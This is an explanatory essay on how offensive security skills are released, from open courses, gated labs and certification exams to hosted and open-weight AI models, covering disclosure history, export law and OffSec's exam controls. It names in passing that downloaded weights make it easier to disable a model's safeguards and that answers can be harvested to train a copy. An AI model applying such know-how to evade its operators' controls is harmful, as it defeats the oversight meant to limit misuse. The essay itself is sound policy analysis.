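# Open and Gated Release of Offensive Cyber Skills, from Security Training to AI Models

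## Dual-use security skills and the ways of releasing them

Offensive security is the practice of finding flaws in computer systems and showing what an intruder could do with them. The skills are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both protective and harmful ends. Companies and governments pay people to use them on their own systems, while criminals and spies, who can learn from the same books, courses and tools, use them on other people's. Anyone who teaches these skills, tests people on them, sells tools built on them or runs an AI model that can apply them has to decide who gets access and on what terms.

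### Flaws, fixes and permission

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid, such as reading another customer's records. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of such flaws, defines a vulnerability more formally on its *Vulnerability* page as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". The definition is broad because a vulnerability can come from a programmer's mistake, a careless setting, or two sound programs that interact badly.

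An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. CERT/CC notes that some exploits only demonstrate that the vulnerability exists, while others help adversaries attack. Researchers who report a vulnerability sometimes include an exploit of the first kind, called a proof of concept.

A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a flaw, though the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also counts changes that add features. The maker repairs the product once, but every operator must then find and update their own copies, and an exploit for the old flaw can keep working against copies that nobody has updated.

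A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner has ordered. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the British government's guidance for its own digital services, says that a vulnerability assessment looks for potential weaknesses, while a penetration test attacks the system to learn how easy they are to exploit. The *CHECK penetration testing* page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares the test to a health check at the doctor's. That comparison fits the purpose but understates the method. According to NIST's *penetration testing* glossary entry, testers often launch real attacks on live systems with the tools and methods intruders use.

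Offensive and defensive skills overlap because finding a flaw takes the same work whatever the finder means to do next. Someone has to understand how a program behaves, guess at a case its programmers overlooked, and check the guess. A defender will then write a patch and an attacker will write an exploit, but even the defender often wants the exploit, since it shows that the flaw is real and how much damage it allows. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get, points out that an AI system that automates penetration testing likewise helps attackers find the same weaknesses it helps defenders find.

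Offensive and defensive skills overlap only in part. *Asymmetry by Design* compares offensive abilities with their defensive counterparts, and some of the pairs are opposites. For example, an intruder has to stay hidden after getting in, while a defender has to notice intruders and respond. A course on responding to break-ins therefore helps an attacker less than a course on finding flaws does. The two sides overlap most in vulnerability research and exploit writing, and release decisions are hardest there.

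Permission is the main difference between a security tester and a criminal intruder. An authorised target is a system whose owner, or someone else entitled to decide, has agreed to the attack. Professionals get this agreement in writing first. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* entry describes a document, settled before the test starts, that sets the constraints and authorises the team to carry out defined activities without further requests.

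British law also makes the crime depend on authorisation. Under the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised when the person has neither the right to control it nor consent from someone who does. It is also an offence to supply an "article", which includes any program or data in electronic form, while intending it to be used for such a crime or believing that it is likely to be. A person who hands out a tool can therefore be guilty because of what they believed about the recipients, even if they never break into anything themselves.

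Permission is a crude test, because some useful research happens without it. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) describes a report by CyberUp, a campaign to reform the Computer Misuse Act, that lists eight jurisdictions with legal protection for security professionals, including Germany, Portugal and the United States. Portugal sets fairly strict conditions. Researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities, must report them immediately, must not install malware and, within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed, must delete any data they obtained. In May 2026 the British government announced that it would include reform of the Act in a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*.

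### Five things that someone can release

"Releasing offensive skills" covers at least five different acts, and they leave very different amounts of work to the recipient.

The oldest way to release security skills is written instruction, such as textbooks, papers, recorded lectures and course notes. A practice environment is a set of deliberately flawed machines that learners may attack without harming anyone. A credential certifies that its holder has passed a test of skill. A ready-made tool is a program that packages part of an expert's work so that other people can run it. An AI model can do some of the work itself by reading unfamiliar code, suggesting where the flaw is and, if it is good enough, writing the exploit. The table lists what the recipient must still supply.

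| Thing released | Time | Talent | Targets | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Long study and practice | All of it | Something to practise on, then a real system | Little, unless the publisher charges |
| Practice environment | Long practice, with quicker feedback | All of it | A real system | Often a subscription |
| Credential | Preparation for the exam | All of it, already learned | A real system, usually a client's or employer's | An exam fee |
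| Ready-made tool | Enough to learn the controls | Enough to choose the tool and read its results | A real system with a weakness the tool can use | Nothing, or a licence fee |
| AI model that does the work | Less as the model improves | Less as the model improves | A real system | A fee to the host, or hardware to run it |

The "Targets" column barely changes. None of the five gives anyone permission to attack a real system, but a criminal doesn't need permission. Users need less time and talent towards the bottom of the table. For most of the field's history, those two requirements did a lot to limit misuse, because anyone who wanted to misuse a textbook first had to become competent.

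Unlike the others, a credential transfers no skill. It gives an employer a reason to trust the holder, which an attacker doesn't need because they have no employer.

Instruction and tools also differ in how much control the giver keeps over their use. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that developers can share software as information, by handing over the files, or lend it as a tool that permits only certain uses. Information about dual-use technology is "how to" information, and he thinks recipients will either know too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive replies and published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of the model.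 The giver also cannot take information back, and recipients can easily pass it on.

A developer can release an AI model either way, and the choice matters a great deal. A trained model's skill lies in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a partner. Its users send requests and receive answers without getting the weights, and the operator can monitor, limit and revoke their use.

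Someone who downloads a model may still be unable to run it. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that consumer hardware is unlikely to run the largest models, so cost remains a barrier. But downloading a model makes it easier to weaken or disable its safeguards, the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what it will do for a user.

### From free publication to withholding

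Release can take several forms between open and closed, though people tend to argue as if those were the only two. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls this a false dichotomy, and the same is true of courses and tools. The least restrictive form is free publication, where anyone may take the material without identifying themselves. Paid release adds a price. Identity-checked release also requires buyers to prove who they are, and perhaps what they want the material for. Staged release widens access over time, starting with a weaker version or a smaller group. In the most restrictive case, the owner withholds the material altogether and may not even admit that it exists.

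A service can combine these options, for example by charging, checking passports and admitting people in waves. Solaiman's scheme for AI models has six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, reachable through a programming interface (a connection that lets other software send requests), downloadable, and fully open. Whether to give access to everyone or only to selected people is a separate choice, for both hosted and downloadable models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still starts from this scheme, but proposes that regulators administer the tiers of access, whereas Solaiman leaves the decision to developers.

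The best-known staged release is that of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI published it in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while researchers inside and outside the company studied possible harms. Shevlane considers this a weak method of control. The smaller versions were worse at producing convincing fake news because they were worse at everything, and nothing stopped people from modifying whichever version they had. Staging can also fail. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

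For cyber skills, *Asymmetry by Design* proposes basing the choice on how capable the model is and how well a given defender could use it. It suggests promoting access to low-risk abilities for everyone, managing access to riskier ones, and denying access to the most dangerous by default, with exceptions for a few defenders. It sketches three tiers of managed access. Major software makers and similar "keystone" defenders would get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller trusted firms and security researchers might get help writing a proof of concept, but no detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else would get the model with its dual-use abilities restricted.

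AI companies now do something similar commercially. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI offered its GPT-6 Cyber model first to a small number of approved customers, and that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives vetted users abilities that its public models might block.

*Asymmetry by Design* warns that withholding a model from all defenders leaves them exposed to any adversary who steals or builds a similar one. Limiting access to a few defenders also tends to favour rich organisations over water utilities, schools and hospitals, which attackers already target.

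### What a gate can do

A gate is a condition that a user must meet before getting access, such as payment, proof of identity, proof of skill or an approved purpose. It can be used to exclude people, record who they are, monitor what they do, and revoke their access later. Few gates do all four, and much confusion comes from assuming that a gate does something it can't.

Exclusion happens only once, at admission. A fee keeps out people who cannot or will not pay, which is a poor way to keep out people who mean harm. An exam keeps out the unskilled, who may be the least dangerous applicants. Recording applicants' names keeps nobody out by itself, but it may deter people who want to stay anonymous, and it gives investigators a starting point.

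The operator of a hosted model can monitor how it is used because the operator sees every request, whereas the publisher of a textbook cannot watch a reader apply it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes how automated filters can check both inputs and outputs, with human reviewers as a supplement.

Even perfect monitoring cannot always establish whether the target's owner has given permission, because an authorised tester and an attacker may type the same request. A filter that judges only the wording must either allow both or block both. Shao notes that restrictions on general-purpose models can block legitimate security work for this reason. This is the best argument for combining the second job with the third, since knowing who is asking supplies some of the information missing from the request.

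A provider can cut people off only if it still controls what they are using. An examining body can cancel a certificate, but the former holder keeps the skill. Sellers of software that runs on the buyer's own machine have some control. Shevlane mentions expiring licence keys, which in theory let the seller revoke access, but he thinks they are less secure than a hosted service. They also don't directly show the seller how the buyer uses the program. The operator of a hosted model can block an account, limit the number of requests, or withdraw an ability from all users when it turns out to be dangerous.

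Access gates don't keep everyone out. Solaiman lists users who share their screens or passwords, or who send downloaded weights to people who never qualified. She still considers gates worth having because each one adds some friction. The operator can stop a shared password from working by closing the account, but can't disable a copied file.

### Capability and channel

A capability is what a person, tool or model can do, regardless of who may ask for it. A channel is the route by which a capability reaches users, such as a public course, a proctored exam, a hosted service or a download. Gates restrict access to channels. The central question about releasing offensive AI is whether a developer can control a model's capability by controlling the channel through which it offers the model.

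A skill cannot be withdrawn once it has been taught. If a company closes its course on finding software flaws, new students lose a teacher, but the graduates keep the skill and can teach it to others.

When a developer shuts down a hosted model that finds security flaws on request, every user immediately loses access to it through that service. Those who never learned to find flaws themselves are left with only the skills they had before. Schools have never had this power over their graduates, and the case for gating AI models rests largely on it.

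The operator's control extends only to the model on its own servers. An exploit the model has already written still works on any unpatched machine. Users may have kept enough of its answers to train a second model, a practice that Shevlane calls model stealing and that operators try to limit with request quotas. If an open-weight model of similar skill exists, people can still run their copies of it.

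## Openly published security training

Anyone with a computer and an internet connection can learn to attack software for free. pwn.college is a collection of exercises that Arizona State University built for its own students and opened to the public in 2020. OpenSecurityTraining2 is a non-profit's library of self-paced classes. OffSec, which sells advanced courses, offers its introductory course *Metasploit Unleashed* for free. Hack The Box and TryHackMe are commercial practice sites that offer some of their content for free, as described in Hack The Box's *Introduction to HTB Labs* and on TryHackMe's subscription page.

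| Provider | Free to anyone | Paid or held back |
|---|---|---|
| pwn.college | Exercises, a browser workspace, lecture videos and slides | Source code and solution scripts for some modules |
| OpenSecurityTraining2 | Self-paced classes and their materials | None of the class materials |
| OffSec | Metasploit Unleashed, and a practice lab for three hours a day | Its main courses and certifications |
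| Hack The Box | 20 current practice machines and the current smaller challenges | Retired machines and official solutions |
| TryHackMe | More than 650 lessons and exercises, and a browser-based attack machine for one hour a day | Most structured courses, unlimited machine time |

### How far the free material goes

The exercises at pwn.college follow the capture-the-flag format. Learners exploit a deliberately flawed program to read a secret string, the flag, which proves success without a human grader. pwn.college's *Syllabus* (2025) for the university's course on system security lists ten modules, including reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), escapes from sandboxes (enclosures that confine untrusted programs), and attacks on the operating system's kernel and the processor's inner workings. Students should already know assembly language, C and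 Python, and have a very good background in operating systems.

That material is demanding, though the site has also had an introductory course since 2022. According to the site, learners must go elsewhere, to competitions and other practice sites, before they can usefully contribute to the industry or to research.

*Open Cybersecurity Education* (Nelson, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 50,000 people had solved at least one pwn.college challenge by November 2025, only about a tenth of them from Arizona State. Solving one challenge doesn't show that someone learned a lot. A better measure is the 3,833 people whose first and latest solutions were more than a year apart, although this includes people who stopped and came back only once. Many students on the advanced course report spending 20 to 30 hours a week on it.

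According to OpenSecurityTraining, Xeno Kovah started the predecessor of OpenSecurityTraining2 in 2011 to host his own classes and those of colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. One current class, Kovah and Udonsi's *C-Family Software Implementation Vulnerabilities*, teaches the same flaws to developers who want to avoid them and to people who want to hunt for them. The public training catalogue of CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, lists some of the older classes. One of these, *Exploits 2*, covers finding bugs in Windows applications and writing exploits that work despite Windows' built-in defences.

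Metasploit Unleashed requires less preparation because it teaches a tool, Metasploit, which is a collection of ready-made exploits that users run through a common set of commands. The course needs no registration, so OffSec has no list of its students. The company recommends it to professionals who are not yet ready to commit to a paid course.

Hack The Box releases one new practice machine a week and retires an old one. Free members can attack the current machines, which have no public solutions on the site. Paying subscribers also get the retired machines, with written and video solutions. The company's separate teaching site has five tiers of lessons. According to Gordon's *Introduction to HTB Academy*, the lowest tier is free and higher tiers generally go deeper. Free TryHackMe users need an account but not a payment card, and the free lessons cover attack and defence from beginner to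 advanced level.

The Czech Technical University in Prague offers the public a free online course on attacking and defending systems. According to the university's *Free Tier Online Class*, the course prepares students for junior penetration testing jobs. In the first two years, 2,348 people from 103 countries enrolled but only 353, about 15 per cent, completed it, according to Stratosphere IPS's *Registrations are OPEN for the “Introduction to Security” course 2026*.

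### From lock-picking to full disclosure

People argued about teaching others to defeat security long before computers existed. In 1851, during the Great Exhibition in London, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked a well-regarded Chubb lock in about 25 minutes. He then spent about 51 hours over 16 days opening a Bramah lock that had sat in its maker's window for decades, with a prize of 200 guineas for anyone who could open it. The demonstrations started a public dispute about whether people should openly discuss the weaknesses of locks.

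Charles Tomlinson's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) argued that thieves already knew more about picking than a book could teach them, while honest buyers needed to know which locks were weak. Hobbs also had a commercial reason to be open about weak locks, since he worked for a rival lock company. His success with the Bramah lock gave burglars little practical help because it took him 51 hours.

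Security researchers had a similar dispute in the 1990s over whether to publish vulnerabilities. Someone who found one could report it privately to the software's maker or to CERT/CC, but makers sometimes delayed acting on these reports while their customers remained unaware of the problem. Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in 1993, let researchers send the details to everyone at once, often with a working exploit. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that makers wrote patches only when publicity forced them to.

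In 1996 Elias Levy, moderator of the Bugtraq mailing list, published the tutorial "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" in the online magazine *Phrack* under the name Aleph One. It explained step by step how to exploit a stack buffer overflow, in which a program writes too much data into a fixed space and overwrites the saved address of the instruction to run next. Many courses still begin with this flaw.

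In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft attacked full disclosure in an essay calling it "information anarchy". Worms such as Code Red had spread that year through vulnerabilities researchers had already made public, and Culp argued that published exploit code helped the people who wrote the worms. Supporters of full disclosure could answer that Microsoft had released a patch before Code Red appeared and that many operators hadn't installed it. Neither side had good statistics on how much publication changed the number of attacks.

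Many researchers settled on a compromise now called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the product's maker, sets a deadline, and then publishes. CERT/CC adopted such a policy in 2000, usually publishing after 45 days whether or not a patch existed. The deadline gives the maker time to act before publication and a reason to do so.

Publishing a vulnerability is riskier than teaching about vulnerabilities in general, because it identifies a flaw in a product people are using and puts every unpatched copy at risk from that day. Students in a course learn about a kind of flaw and practice on a program that contains it, but they still have to find the flaw in a real product. Evidence that full disclosure did harm would therefore be only weak evidence about the harm done by courses.

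### The Calgary virus-writing course

In May 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course called Computer Viruses and Malware, in which students would write viruses, worms and Trojan horses (harmful programs disguised as useful ones). Fisher (2003) wrote in *University of Calgary to Offer Virus-Writing Class* that it might be the first such class anywhere. ITBusiness.ca reported that universities in the United States and Europe already taught the subject, but that Calgary's assignments would require students to create malware.

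John Aycock, who taught the virus-writing course, believed that a professional who wanted to stop viruses should also be able to write one. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) reported his view and rejected it. In a joint statement quoted in eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy*, two networks of anti-virus professionals opposed the course and argued that students could dissect the many viruses already on the internet. Graham Cluley of the anti-virus company Sophos told Times Higher Education that 80,000 viruses already existed and the world didn't need more breaking out of universities. The university refused to drop the course.

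The critics complained both that writing viruses was dangerous and that it was unnecessary. Calgary's precautions addressed the danger. The class had 16 students, who would also study law and ethics, according to Edmonton Journal's *Viruses 101* (2003). They wrote their malware under controlled conditions in a dedicated laboratory. Independent reviewers examined the laboratory's safeguards, and anti-virus researchers looked at parts of them. The designers hoped to set a standard for such laboratories, like the one for biohazard laboratories.

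Critics also complained that the exercise was unnecessary, which better laboratory security could not resolve. They had a reasonable point, because dissecting an existing virus does teach a student how that virus works. Writing a new one teaches how an author looks for a case that current defences miss. Whether that extra lesson justifies the extra risk depends on how good the containment is, so this complaint was connected to the one about safety.

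In *Teaching Viruses and Worms*, the security writer Bruce Schneier reported that no new malware escaped from a similar class at Sonoma State University in California, despite fears of an outbreak. He also reported that no student wrote a virus for a class project, so this one class is weak evidence about the safety of writing viruses.

In 2005 the University of Calgary extended its teaching to spam and spyware. Virus Bulletin's *University of Calgary teaches spam* (2005) still called the methods controversial, but EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* described a warmer response than in 2003. The head of SurfControl, a company that sold filtering software, said he would prefer to hire engineers who had already learned how spam and spyware work.

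Calgary's course was strict by the standards of later open training. pwn.college has no seat limit or locked room, and Nelson and colleagues thank the US Department of Defense, including its research agency DARPA, for supporting their work. The difference in restrictions partly reflects the subject matter, since a virus can spread on its own if it leaves the laboratory, while an exploit written for a practice program works only against that program.

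### The case for openness, premise by premise

The case for open teaching rests on four premises, which are easier to assess separately because some support only part of the conclusion.

**Determined attackers can learn anyway.** Tomlinson made this argument about thieves. It is a good argument against closing one course while many others stay open, but a weaker defence of open training as a whole, because it then holds only if attackers could learn without any of that training. It also doesn't cover less determined attackers. Nelson and colleagues split hard exploits into small steps and gave learners a ready-made workspace because newcomers were getting stuck, and those changes also help impatient criminals.

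Defenders of openness can reply that learners still have considerable work to do. An impatient criminal is unlikely to spend 20 hours a week learning about kernels when they could buy a stolen password. This reply is convincing for advanced exploit writing, but less so for a course on running a tool such as Metasploit, where a beginner can get useful results much sooner.

**There are many defenders, and they often have little money.** *CTF for education* (2026) reports that nearly half of computer science students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison graduate without taking a course in security. Many of them will write software that other people depend on. Paid training can also quickly become expensive. Hack The Box raised the price of its top monthly plan from $68 to $125 in October 2026, according to its *Pricing changes on HTB Academy*, though it also replaced a limited monthly allowance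 with unlimited access to lessons.

Free courses help attackers who can't afford training as much as they help defenders who can't. A provider could instead charge everyone and offer scholarships to hospitals, schools and small utilities, but scholarships reach only people who know they need training and can prove who they are. A student without an employer may be unable to prove a professional purpose, and a programmer may not realise that security is part of the job. Open courses reach both, but they also reach some people whom a scholarship committee would have turned down.

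Free tuition doesn't remove every barrier for organizations with few resources. A small water company with one overworked technician can't spare that person for 20 hours of training a week. It would probably benefit more from a secure product or outside help than from an excellent free course on exploits.

**Secrecy hides weaknesses from people who could fix them.** Bramah's customers trusted his lock partly because nobody had opened it, and they learned whether that trust was justified only when somebody tried. The objection is that knowing about a weakness protects people only if they can act on it. The owner of a weak lock had to buy another, and a hospital may have to keep using an old scanner whose maker no longer supplies patches. Publicizing the weakness may then help intruders years before it helps the owner.

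This objection is stronger against disclosing particular vulnerabilities than against teaching. A programmer who understands buffer overflows can avoid writing a new one, so there is no flaw to patch. But old equipment has many of the kinds of flaws that introductory courses cover, and its owners gain little from better-educated programmers until they can replace it.

**Skill comes from practice more than from text.** If so, a published explanation helps an attacker less than it seems to. Nelson and colleagues saw something similar in their teaching. Years of recorded help sessions contained partial or complete solutions, and students who skipped straight to the answers came away with a superficial and brittle understanding. The researchers present this as a teaching observation and ran no controlled experiment.

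Open providers now give away vulnerable machines, workspaces and advice from experienced volunteers as well as text. Readers of *Phrack* had to find these for themselves. *CTF for education* lists as an advantage that learners can practise safely without third-party oversight. If free training is valuable because it supplies practice, its defenders cannot consistently argue that it is harmless because readers lack practice.

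A better reply is that open practice makes some attackers more skilled but helps many more defenders. This is plausible because many learners are students or want jobs in security. However, it depends on who enrols and what they do later, and a provider that doesn't ask for names would struggle to test it.

### How export law treats published teaching

Export control is one of the few areas of law where the rules depend directly on whether technical knowledge is public. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a non-binding agreement among about 40 states on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each member applies the shared list through its own laws.

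In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. To meet the definition, software must avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protective measures. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution path so that it runs instructions from outside. Many ordinary exploits fit this description.

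The members controlled the systems that generate, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing such software, but not the software itself. In export law "technology" includes technical information, so the technology control could cover a detailed explanation of how to write an exploit. The list's general notes exempt technology in the public domain. This exemption protects open courses, but it did not protect a researcher who privately emailed an unpublished vulnerability to a software maker abroad.

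In 2015 the US Department of Commerce proposed rules to apply the Wassenaar controls, but withdrew the proposal after researchers objected strongly. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls on technology. Vulnerability disclosure here means reporting a vulnerability to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. The exemption depends on the purpose of the exchange, so it covers private reports but not the sale of the same information to a broker.

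The United States put its version into effect in 2022. It included a licence exception for many exports of cybersecurity items, but exporters cannot use the exception if they know that someone will use the item against a system without its owner's authorisation. The US Export Administration Regulations do not cover most unclassified technology and software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example on an open website or in a library. Some encryption software is treated differently. The regulations also exclude information released through catalogue courses and teaching laboratories at academic institutions.

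Under US export law, training material can count as published even if it is sold, because the definition includes subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy them. It may not count if the seller chooses the buyers. A company that teaches exploit writing only to approved foreign customers, and forbids them to share the notes, may have to consider an export licence or an exception. It generally doesn't have to if it posts the same notes on an open website. The law therefore favours open publishers over careful private teachers, even though the private teachers know more about who is learning.

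The exclusion applies only to export controls. The supply offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act depends on what the supplier intends or believes, and it has no general exemption for published material.

### Protection without control over learners

Open training most directly reduces ignorance among defenders, including people who don't yet know they will become defenders. It also reduces dependence on a few vendors. OpenSecurityTraining2 publishes its materials under open licences so that other instructors can use and adapt them, and a new teacher can continue where the last one stopped. At pwn.college, Nelson and colleagues received 447 proposed changes from 125 contributors over five years. The servers still need funding, but a copied course can remain available after its original sponsor stops supporting it.

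Openly published training also lets more people check sellers' security claims. A company can call a lock or a program secure for years if nobody outside the company has the skill to test it. Customers who can't test products themselves benefit when independent researchers can, provided those researchers are free to report what they find.

Open training cannot select its learners by purpose. Difficult exercises favour people with patience and technical ability, but criminals can have both. Providers often cannot identify their learners either. For example, pwn.college's *Syllabus* (2025) advises anyone who wants to be anonymous not to use their real name. A provider can close an account for misconduct, but the person can open another or study from downloaded material.

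pwn.college asks learners not to post solutions online because universities use the exercises to grade students, but it admits, "Obviously, we can't enforce this". It keeps the source code and solution scripts for some modules private, and invites educators and other people it trusts to ask about working on them. This restriction protects the homework, but anyone may still learn the techniques.

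## Gated labs and exams

OffSec gives away its Metasploit course but charges for its best-known training, PEN-200. This self-study course in penetration testing prepares people for the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) exam and certificate. To get the certificate, a customer has to pay a fee, prove their identity, sit an exam under observation, and follow rules that continue to apply after the exam. Most of the strict checks come after the teaching, which suggests that they are meant to protect the certificate rather than to limit who learns the skills.

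### From enrolment to certificate

PEN-200 is a foundational course. OffSec's *PEN-200 Onboarding* lists what students should already know, including how networks address and deliver data and how to administer Windows and Linux machines, but the registration steps don't include a test of this. A new customer chooses a product, enters personal details, accepts the terms and pays. OffSec tells customers to use the name on their government ID, which they will need for the exam. Subscribers can open the course immediately after paying.

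Minors and people who may be under sanctions face checks earlier. OffSec accepts 16- and 17-year-olds only if a parent or guardian signs their application, and accepts nobody younger. OffSec's *Terms and Conditions* require customers to warrant that they are neither sanctioned nor affiliated with anyone who is. A customer whose account shows "Failed SDN Check" must send a scan of an identity document, according to OffSec's *What to do if my account's status is in Failed SDN Check*. SDN usually stands for Specially Designated Nationals, the people and organizations on the US Treasury's main sanctions list.

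In September 2026, OffSec's *Pricing* listed 90 days of the course, with its labs and one exam attempt, at $1,749, and a year with two attempts at $2,749. A temporary sale reduced these prices to $1,499 and $2,199. People who have learned elsewhere could buy the exam alone for $1,699, which was $50 less than the 90-day package at full price and $200 more than the package during the sale. Sellers bundle products for many reasons, but these prices are consistent with customers paying mainly for the certificate.

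OffSec keeps its course labs, which contain deliberately vulnerable machines, separate from the internet. It warns that trying the same exercises on a live system without the owner's permission would be illegal. The company routinely monitors what customers do in its products. Watermarks in downloaded books and videos identify the buyer, which helps OffSec trace leaked copies.

On exam day, the candidate must first pass checks by a proctor, an OffSec employee who watches by webcam. The candidate shows a valid government photo ID in English, with a name that matches their account. They then show the room with the webcam, share every screen, display all running programs and run a script so the proctor can check the computer. OffSec bans phones at the desk, and it bans headphones unless the candidate has an approved medical need. The webcam must stay on even during breaks, but the proctor can't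 hear the candidate. OffSec records the sessions and keeps the recordings briefly.

The exam lasts 23 hours and 45 minutes and uses six vulnerable machines on a private network. Three are independent and carry 20 points each, ten for getting in and ten for gaining full control. The other three carry 40 points together and form a small company network that uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and computers. The candidate starts that part with a username and password, as if a break-in had already begun. The pass mark is 70 out of 100.

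Candidates prove each success by finding a particular file on the machine and submitting its contents with a screenshot. They then have another 24 hours to submit a report that would let a competent reader repeat every attack. They can lose all the points for a machine if they document the attack poorly.

OffSec bans automatic exploitation tools in its exam and allows candidates to use Metasploit's exploits against only one machine. It also bans AI chatbots, which it treats as third-party help. OffSec wants to test whether candidates can find and exploit vulnerabilities themselves. A real intruder can use any tool that works, so the exam measures someone's own skill better than it measures the damage they could do.

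OffSec's rules on sharing still apply after the course ends. Its *Academic Policy* bars students from selling or passing on course materials and requires them to keep their exam reports, lab reports and walkthroughs (step-by-step solutions) confidential "at all times after". It also bars them from using the skills illegally, unethically or to harm anyone. OffSec's *Am I allowed to do what I want with my course materials* treats sharing a login the same as sharing a downloaded copy.

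OffSec suspends an account while it investigates a possible violation. According to OffSec's *What happens if someone is found to be cheating*, the penalties for a confirmed violation include a lifetime ban and the loss of certificates already issued. A holder can also lose a certificate if another candidate uses the holder's exam notes, no matter how long ago the holder passed. OffSec's *Can my certification and/or badge ever be revoked* also lists using a certificate in unethical practices as grounds for revocation. These penalties can end a security career, but they matter little to a criminal who took the course only to learn.

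### The course that OffSec teaches only in person

EXP-401, OffSec's most advanced course, teaches people to write exploits that get past the defences in modern Windows systems. According to OffSec's *Get your OSEE certification with EXP-401*, the course covers attacks on the Windows kernel and large applications that many companies use, and leads to a 72-hour exam in which candidates must find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in a virtual lab.

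OffSec teaches EXP-401 only in person. Its *EXP-401 FAQ* says the course has no online content and instructors hand out the practice machines on USB drives. Students should already have written Windows exploits and be able to use a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. Places are also scarce and expensive. *OffSec EXP-401*, a listing from the Japanese security conference CODE BLUE, offered 20 places on a five-day class in Tokyo in November 2026 at a provisional price of 1,760,000 yen.

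These conditions restrict access to the knowledge much more than PEN-200's do, since there is no online course to copy and there are few seats. But OffSec says it teaches in person because students need a lot of interaction with instructors. It sets requirements for skill and equipment and admits no one under 18, but its requirements don't cover what students plan to do afterwards.

pwn.college's kernel exercises and OpenSecurityTraining's older Windows class cover some of the same ground for free. What EXP-401 adds is current material on particular Windows defences and a week with someone who can explain it.

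### Testers who need government clearance

A client who orders a penetration test lets a stranger attack its own systems, which is a more immediate risk than the one a school takes on what its students will do later. CHECK is the NCSC's scheme for approving companies that test British government systems and other sensitive networks. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every tester to have a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council and at least SC clearance. The Cyber Scheme, a British organisation that examines security testers, describes this clearance as background checks and vetting by the government's security services.

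The professional titles still depend on technical exams. CREST, a non-profit that accredits testing companies and runs exams, is one of the bodies whose certificates count. CREST says title holders must keep a valid qualifying certificate and pass a recognised exam every three years.

A CHECK company must also agree with its client which systems the testers may attack, and the client must learn in advance which tools the testers plan to use. Testers must not deliberately damage anything, and after the test they must, as far as possible, remove whatever they left behind. The NCSC also requires the contract to let the company send it a copy of the report.

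CHECK therefore controls access to clients' systems but not to the skill. An applicant who fails vetting can still take PEN-200, practise for free and work for private clients who don't ask for clearance. Controlling access to systems is a modest aim, but the scheme can achieve it because permission to test a system comes from its owner, and a tester can't copy that permission from someone else.

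### What is lost when exam material leaks

In January 2019 someone began publishing solutions to challenges from the OSCP exam. According to OffSec's *Cheating Attempts and the OSCP* (2019), this person claimed that buying walkthroughs was widespread, that proctoring did not stop it and that OffSec had ignored earlier warnings. OffSec removed the leaked machines from the exam and added new ones over the following days. It called this standard procedure because such leaks happen occasionally.

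An attacker could do little with one of those solutions, because it shows how to break into a machine that OffSec made vulnerable on purpose, on a private network the attacker has no reason to enter. The technique might be useful elsewhere, but free courses already have many worked examples. Some of the exploits candidates use are also public, and OffSec tells candidates in its current exam guide to link to any exploit they used unmodified. But a solution could help a candidate who is about to face the same machine pass an exam they would otherwise fail.

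That conclusion comes from what the solutions contained. OffSec published no measurements of the harm and no figures for how many people had cheated, and as the seller of the certificate it had a reason to describe the problem as under control. It did admit that cheaters sometimes obtain a certificate. Employers may then hire people who can't do the job, and the employers' clients may keep using systems with undiscovered flaws.

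OffSec described some of its methods for catching cheats. It sometimes leaves known sellers of walkthroughs alone so it can see what they are selling. It changes exam machines but keeps them looking similar, so a candidate with an old solution doesn't realise it is out of date. After catching someone, it checks past exams for others who used the same method. These measures protect the exam's results even when a particular machine is no longer secret.

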